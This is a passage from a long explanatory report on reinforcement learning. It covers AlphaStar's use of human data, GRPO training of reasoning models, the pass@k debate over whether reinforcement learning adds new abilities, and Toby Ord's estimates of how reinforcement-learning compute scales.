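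AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players. Up to about 180 people were rated higher, and Wünsch's rating was 6,336. AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman in the sense of beating the best players, but it played the game without OpenAI Five's simplifications. Vinyals and colleagues also note that anonymity gave opponents little chance to find and exploit its weaknesses over repeated games.

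### What human data and the league contributed

The researchers tested the components separately in shorter training runs, using one map and only Protoss. The ratings below use their own scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the usual Elo scale.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
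| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game, which scored 418. When human play served only as the starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to the imitator. Keeping the program close to human play throughout training added 380 more.

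The league mattered less for average strength. Starting from human play, a program trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,540 for one that also played past opponents. But the self-play program forgot more, winning about 46 per cent of its games against the past version that beat it most often, while the other program won about 70 per cent. Adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the other exploiters raised it to 1,824.

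In Go, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games within a day. The StarCraft II results do not show that self-play from scratch must fail in that game, although they look like the opposite of the Go result. Each of these runs had 10 billion steps, which the full system would process in just over two days, while its full training took 44 days. The study included no full-length run without human data. Plain self-play with more compute, which was enough in Go, had therefore not been shown to be enough in StarCraft II.

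AlphaGo Zero also learned from a tree search, which neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five had. OpenAI Five learned from scratch, without data from human games, but it still used human knowledge, because its designers gave it detailed rewards and fixed rules for buying items. These probably provided some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from human games.

### The case that human data sets a limit

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and jointly led the AlphaStar team, has since argued for relying much less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot, on its own, make it superhuman at many important ones. They expect useful human text to run out soon, and point out that by definition it does not contain new theorems or technologies.

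Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on experts judging an AI's proposals in advance, because the AI cannot learn that an idea is good if the experts underrate it. They want what they call grounded rewards, which measure what actually happened. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe. They also want systems that keep learning over months or years, as animals do, instead of training once and then answering short requests.

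They illustrate the danger with history. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that learns only from human writing cannot do.

Training on human data doesn't always impose a ceiling on performance. Zhang and colleagues' chess models became better than the players they imitated, at least when those players were weak. AlphaStar started from a model that imitated human players and had an average rating of 3,699, and it finished at about 6,050. Human data did apparently limit AlphaStar in one respect. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but Vinyals and colleagues think it made little use of this because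 it had learned from people. Its final rating was also close to that of the best players in its data, which could reflect a ceiling or just the point at which training stopped.

### The reply from exploration

Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human text, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect considerable progress from this approach. The best argument for their view is the one AlphaStar's designers made about aircraft. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a system sometimes produces, and a system without human examples might never produce the right behaviour.

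Human examples can greatly reduce the number of attempts a system needs before its first reward. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step and a reward only at the end. A system that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would use up any realistic amount of computing power before its first reward. A system that has learned enough from human examples to choose correctly 70 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so it can start learning almost immediately.

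Self-play partly avoids this problem, because one side wins nearly every game however badly both play. A beginner at Go therefore gets a useful reward from the start. A hard mathematics problem gives no such reward, because every random attempt at a proof fails. Human data may therefore be needed more in the very fields where AI companies hope to repeat the success in games.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data has reduced the need for exploration, and say that a small amount of it may make a large amount of independent learning possible. Their main example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million of its own. The remaining disagreement is largely about how long human examples should keep shaping a system once it has started to learn for itself. AlphaStar's tests favour a longer influence,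 but they were short runs of one game. Researchers have also used reasoning models to test directly a separate question, whether reinforcement learning takes a language model beyond what it could already do after reading human text.

### Two companies built on experience

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. Its stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reported that he was negotiating for about a billion dollars of initial funding. According to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

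By September, investors valued Ineffable Intelligence at 5 billion dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of the new cofounders, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including the paper that found human data critical to its performance. Funding and recruitment on this scale show that well-informed people take the idea seriously, but they can't be compared with AlphaStar's results.

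Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, also to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. He rejects human examples, and in the summary of their Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, both founders also call synthetic data (training material that programs generate) "a big mistake". They also hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction.

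This view separates Oak Lab's approach from that of OpenAI Five, which trained in a simulator and then stopped learning. Berner and colleagues suggested that their method could solve any continuous contest between two teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. If Sutton and Javed are right, most important problems don't meet that condition, because they can't be simulated well enough.

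Learning from physical experience would weaken the link between compute and progress. Renting more processors gave OpenAI 250 years of Dota 2 practice per day, but it would not make a drug trial finish sooner. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experience takes may naturally limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

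## Reasoning models: does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among them?

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Since 2024, they have followed pre-training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so that the model learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. These reasoning models score far higher than their base models in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model select more reliably among solutions it could already produce. In the second case, reasoning models interpolate in the methodological sense, and pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

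### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an early and unusually clean example of a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. It started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program computed it by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the requested format.

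Training repeats a short cycle. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update then makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of the others less likely. This method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), limits the size of each change in the same way as PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, but compares each reward with the group's average instead of a value estimate.

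Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the trained model scored 86.7 per cent. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its own steps, although nobody had shown it how. Many people concluded that reinforcement learning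 was discovering new ways to reason, as it had in Go.

### Counting problems solved in k attempts

The AIME score shows how often the model is right, but leaves open whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, they draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n would include a correct one:

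pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and at large k it measures coverage, the share of problems a model can solve within k attempts.

A model can gain accuracy and lose coverage at the same time. Imagine a base model that has a 2 per cent chance on every problem. After training, it has an 80 per cent chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the rest. At k = 1, the base model scores 2 per cent and the trained model 0.6 × 80, or 48 per cent. At k = 256, the base model solves

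1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4 per cent

of the problems, while the trained model still cannot solve more than 60 per cent. The curves cross at 46 attempts. A student who wants one answer should use the trained model. Someone with a reliable checker and enough compute for hundreds of attempts would do better with the base model.

### The evidence for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, most of them released by other groups. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from GSM8K's school problems to AIME. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with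 pictures, though these had already learned to follow instructions before the reinforcement learning.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models that other groups had trained to do well on AIME started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k increased. The programming results followed the same pattern and are harder to dismiss, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

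The two versions also mostly solved the same problems. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of the same 20.

To see how coverage changes during training, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

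| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came after step 150. In the same period, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the model may have overfitted to a small set of problems. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The crossing did not appear in every test, since all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on the easier MATH500 benchmark.

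Less varied answers explain part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved but stayed below the base model's. A penalty for moving away from the base model, similar to the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play, left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

#### Are the trained model's solutions likely under the base model?

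Solving the same problems doesn't prove that the two models use the same reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the base model gives to token t after the problem and all earlier tokens. A low value means that the base model would have found each next word unsurprising. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers, so they resembled what the base model was most inclined to write.

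The comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over an answer's tokens, so it is poor at detecting a single new idea. One token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1 per cent, even if the solution depends on that token.

#### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model that tries often enough may also guess a right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems solved by the base model (excluding a seventh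 that was ambiguous) and four of six solved by the trained model.

The reasoning is harder to judge than these counts suggest. One of the base model's responses, printed as correct, works out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, recognises the error and starts again, so this kind of self-correction existed before any reinforcement learning. Its equation is right, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

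#### Distillation and formatting

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, can expand coverage. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, its full reasoning model. It scored well above its base model at every k they measured. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, whereas current reinforcement learning draws on those already in the base model. The comparison shows that pass@k can detect an expansion, but it gives little evidence about where the teacher's patterns came from, since R1 itself had been trained with reinforcement learning.

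Some of the gain from short training may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. The largest changes concerned layout, such as line breaks, arithmetic signs and the markers around an answer. Strict accuracy, which required the right answer in the right format, rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When the researchers added the same internal changes to the untrained model as it wrote, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2 per cent.

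They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that a second small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and was right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt. It could therefore already solve these problems before training, though GSM8K is easy by current standards and would be likely to give this result.

### Why the number of attempts needs a limit

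Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the chance of generating a particular 1,000-token solution at random is about 1 in 10⁵¹⁷⁶. Unless the number of attempts, k, is limited, every solution counts as "already in the base model" and the claim cannot be false.

Any limit on the number of attempts is partly arbitrary. At the odds of 1 in 10,000 given for AlphaGo's move 37, a player would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the move within 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly find it within 100,000.

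Failure at k = 1,024 also doesn't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. After 1,024 failures in a row, its chance of success on one attempt could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Reinforcement learning may draw hundreds of thousands of answers across all its problems, so it can find a rare success that the test of the base model missed and make it common. This is selection, but for most practical purposes the model has gained an ability.

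### Longer training and partial credit

Some researchers think experiments like Yue's stopped too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed even after many attempts. The gains in coverage were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and small or absent where it was already strong.

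Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a mathematical reason why coverage might first shrink and then grow. They consider a model choosing one token, v, from several. On average, an update changes the score that determines v's probability in proportion to

π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

where π is the current probability of a token, A is its advantage, and the sum covers all the other tokens u. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a token that the model rarely chooses hardly changes. Early training therefore strengthens familiar successful choices at the expense of the others, including rare ones that might be better. As a familiar choice approaches certainty, 1 − π(v) approaches zero and its growth slows. A better choice that turns up occasionally can then gain on it.

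This can only happen if the rare choice earns more reward than the familiar one. With a pass-or-fail reward, no method can score higher than one that always passes. Longer training should therefore help most on problems that the familiar methods often fail to solve, which agrees with the ProRL results. Du and colleagues saw a modest effect of the same kind when they trained their model for 2,000 more steps after its progress had apparently stopped. Its accuracy, ignoring format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

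*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic case. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the model's pre-training data. One set of puzzles asks for a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but after training it solved all of them.

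Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't achieve this, because every answer failed and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The researchers began instead by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward alone soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally produced a complete solution. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1 per cent of puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

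By the 128-attempt standard, the model learned to do something its starting version could not. Training drew 768 answers per step, so after 17 steps it had made more attempts than the 12,800 in the test of the starting model. But the number of attempts alone does not explain the result, because pass-or-fail training drew answers at the same rate and made no progress. Partial credit was essential, and people supplied it, much as OpenAI's researchers supplied detailed rewards for Dota 2. It was easy to provide here because each program came with many tests, whereas a mathematical proof has no equally simple measure of being nearly right.

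In a related set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could solve harder versions of familiar problems and problems that combined skills they had learned separately, but did much worse when a problem called for a qualitatively different approach.

### Building new skills from old ones

A model may have all the skills that a problem requires and still fail to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied this with invented biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned some facts during training and had to read others in the prompt. A question that required both might ask what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the partner is.

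A model that practised the two skills separately, by imitating worked examples, correctly answered only 24 per cent of combined questions that involved an unfamiliar type of relationship. A model that imitated solutions to combined questions scored 18 per cent on these, but 90 per cent when the pattern of relationships was familiar. Both models then underwent reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model that had practised the skills separately improved greatly and stayed clearly ahead of its earlier version even at k = 512. For the other model, the curves before and after reinforcement learning met by k = 32.

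The same reinforcement learning extended one model's coverage but only made the other more reliable. Models that had learned just one of the two skills improved much less, so the researchers called both skills a strict prerequisite.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows that having the parts is not enough either. Qu used two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (with 9 wrapping round to 2, for instance). Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. The models first learned each operation almost perfectly. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of combined sequences, and all of them received the same reinforcement learning. The results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

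| Combined examples seen | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Without combined examples, the model never produced a complete solution, so it never earned a reward. With 100 examples, it sometimes succeeded, and training raised both accuracy and coverage. With 300, it could already solve most problems, and training mainly made it more reliable. The dispute may therefore come partly from researchers testing models at different starting points. A strong base model on a familiar mathematics benchmark is like the model in the last row of the table, with little coverage left to gain.

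Two of Qu's results complicate this account. A Gemma model trained without combined examples also solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 47.6 per cent. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before this training, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. Some models that had never practised the second operation separately also learned to use it in complete solutions after 300 combined examples, but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Separate tests can therefore miss a skill that a model can use in a complete solution.

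#### A grammar that makes every step visible

In these experiments it is hard to tell what the model does differently after training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (July 2026) used a task in which each step could be checked. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of symbol replacements that followed a fixed set of rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol. It earned a reward of 1 if it got there with correctly formatted steps, even if some replacements broke the rules.

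Answers were limited to 256 tokens. For the harder problems, a solution that took one step at a time was too long to fit, so the model had to find shortcuts. In the two hardest groups, which had 16 problems each, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The researchers could see how the model had done this. Training first made its single steps more reliable, and later the model began to merge them. For example, it replaced "bae" with "a" directly, which combines the two rules above. It also made independent replacements at the same time. It reused these combined steps across problems, so they weren't just lucky accidents.

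A comparison method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful answers, improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts. When an answer reaches the right symbol despite an invalid step, imitation teaches the model that step too. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so it discourages steps that occur more often in them than in successful ones.

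The pre-training data also mattered. The combined steps emerged reliably only if the data included long runs of replacements that shortened the string. When such replacements were just as frequent but scattered among others, the model developed the combined steps less.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logical circuits. The model first learned single steps from examples. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required.

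These results count against interpolation in the methodological sense. The shortcuts were absent from the examples, and the starting model did not combine them into solutions within 1,024 attempts. However, the researchers made the problems hard by limiting answer length. With room for longer answers, the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time. In that case, training taught it a more efficient method, not how to solve a new kind of problem.

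### Why coverage rises on some tests and falls on others

A group at Berkeley has since found both effects in the same trained models (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026). They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems.

On most mathematics tests, accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The outcome also depended on the model and the training data. On the 2025 AIME, coverage moved in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma. On a set of programming contests, whether Qwen's coverage rose or fell depended on whether the researchers trained it on mathematics alone or added 5,000 programming problems.

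The researchers also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training. They collected 16 answers per question from each version on 240 questions, and had a language model sort the answers by approach. Algebra and checking every case, for example, would count as two approaches. The trained model used fewer approaches per question than the base model, 2.66 against 3.24, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, a much faster method.

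Sixteen answers are too few to show that a route was missing from the base model. A route that the base model takes 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Another 16 answers from the base model would have included some new routes too. The 12.7 per cent is therefore best read as a change in what the model usually does, which is compatible with either side of the dispute.

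Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model in which reinforcement learning only changes how often a language model chooses each strategy. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems whose chance of success is around 1 in 1,000 per attempt. If training raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1024 for the problem rises from about 10 to 87 per cent. The reverse change lowers it by as much. Pass@1024 can therefore rise without any new strategies, so even the BoxNet result does not prove that the model invented one. But the explanation assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it is not evidence that training never adds any.

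#### Transfer and forgetting

The same reasoning applies to whether training in one subject helps in others. In the simplified model, training strengthens the strategies that work for most of the training problems. The trained model then does better on new tasks that need one of these strategies. It gets worse at tasks that need a strategy training has suppressed, which researchers call forgetting.

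In the experiments, training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics, but its effect on programming, planning and general knowledge varied. When Qwen and Gemma were trained on identical data, one model improved and the other got worse on many of these other tasks. Adding programming problems improved performance in programming, but not on every other task.

Training both models to imitate 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model generally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many but improved on some, and it scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than it did after reinforcement learning. Qwen may have forgotten less because the solutions were probably closer to what it would already have written. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imitation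 favours only the strategies shown in the examples, while reinforcement learning favours any that succeed and so keeps more of the model's earlier habits.

These results are mixed evidence on whether the model is only interpolating in the statistical sense. Some skill carries over to subjects the reinforcement learning never covered, which would be hard to explain if the model could only handle problems like those it had practised. But nobody could have predicted from the improvement in mathematics which other subjects would improve and which would get worse.

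### Small models and frontier systems

The language models in these experiments had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero's base model was about 20 times as large as the largest of them. Most of the training runs were also short. Cheng and colleagues' main runs lasted 200 steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base version with much longer training.

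A larger base model could shift the answer toward either selection or new abilities. It solves more problems at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning has more correct solutions to select from and less coverage to gain. It also has more component skills, and Qu's experiments suggest that a model can combine these skills once a few complete solutions appear. Frontier systems (the most capable at a given time) also learn from tasks in which they use tools and respond to the results over many steps. Yue and colleagues cite the lack of such interaction as one possible reason for the limit they found.

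Outsiders can seldom test whether reinforcement learning has added an ability or selected an existing one. The test requires both the base model and the trained one, and the companies behind the leading closed models do not release their base models. A base model's pass@k before training would help forecasters estimate how much reinforcement learning can add. But it would have badly misled them on Manufactoria, where the model scored zero in 128 attempts before training and 100 per cent afterwards.

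## Reasoning models: how much capability more reinforcement learning buys

Pass@k tests compare a model before and after training. Forecasters also need to know how performance changes as developers do more reinforcement learning. Jones measured this for Hex with about 200 small networks. For the leading language models, outsiders depend on a few charts that companies have chosen to publish, and the most discussed come from OpenAI.

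### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME questions. In one, accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose with inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer, which grows with the length of its chain of thought. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis, and the points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off both charts.

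When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a longer training curve, measured on a different version of AIME. The curve covered three orders of magnitude of reinforcement-learning compute for o1 and a further order of magnitude for o3.

### Ord's exchange rate

In October 2025, Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used these charts to compare the returns from the two kinds of compute. He read the following values from them:

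| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute in training as in inference. Using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning therefore gives about the same gain as using 100 times as much for inference, and ten times as much gives about the same gain as three times as much for inference.

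Small errors in reading the slopes change these factors a lot. A 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute if the slope is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, about 7,400 times if it is 15.5, and only 1,000 times if it is 20. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore rough, but all of these values are far above 100.

The inference slope is fairly typical. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that some other combinations of model and benchmark improve more slowly or level off below 80 per cent.

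Ord also checked the exchange rate against later models. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, it should need about a third as many tokens for the same score, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and inferred another tenfold increase from the result. The models may also differ in pre-training and training problems, and any improvement from those differences would be counted as an effect of compute.

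Ord thinks the main effect of reinforcement learning is to make long chains of thought useful. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the model it was probably built on. With chains of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using chains about 30 times as long. If the better performance requires those chains, every answer costs about 30 times as much.

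Ord's least certain step compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each generation of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord took 100 times the training to be worth about 1,000 times the inference, based on the Hex experiments. Squaring that 1,000 gives 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning to match one generation's jump in pre-training, a figure he calls an educated guess. The exchange rates from the two Hex studies would give anything from about 50,000 to 2.6 million times, and searching a game tree is quite different from writing a chain of thought.

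### Why the first gains were cheap

Poor returns matter little while reinforcement learning is a tiny part of the training bill. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs r. Ten times as much reinforcement learning then multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

Ord's example for the step from o1 to o3 assumes that reinforcement learning started at about 1 per cent of pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a share of 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero.

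| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total cost before | Total cost after a tenfold increase | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 3.75% | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

In the first row, a developer pays 9 per cent more for training and gets the same benefit as from making answers three times as long. That is an excellent bargain for a company with many users. When the two kinds of training cost the same, getting that benefit again multiplies the training bill by 5.5, and each further gain of the same size multiplies it by nearly ten.

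A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4's training compute was split equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that reinforcement-learning compute had already grown about a million times while total training cost had at most doubled. Increasing reinforcement-learning compute another million times would also multiply the total by a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), that would mean replacing every processor with five data centres of the original size and using five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase. A month later, his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for a factor of 10 or 100.

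Further training can still be worthwhile after that point, because a developer pays for it once but pays for longer answers every time the model responds. Suppose pre-training and reinforcement learning have each cost 1 unit. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold costs 9 more units, while tripling the length of every answer adds twice the cost of running the model. At Ord's exchange rate, the two give the same improvement, so the extra training is cheaper if running the model would otherwise cost more than 4.5 units over its lifetime, or 2.25 times the original training bill. Ord says the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. But the next tenfold increase costs 90 units and is worthwhile only if running the model would otherwise cost more than 45, so this reason for further training soon stops applying.

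### How much a model can learn from one attempt

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning scales poorly because each attempt gives the model so little information. He makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

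In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits from each token for most of training. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3.

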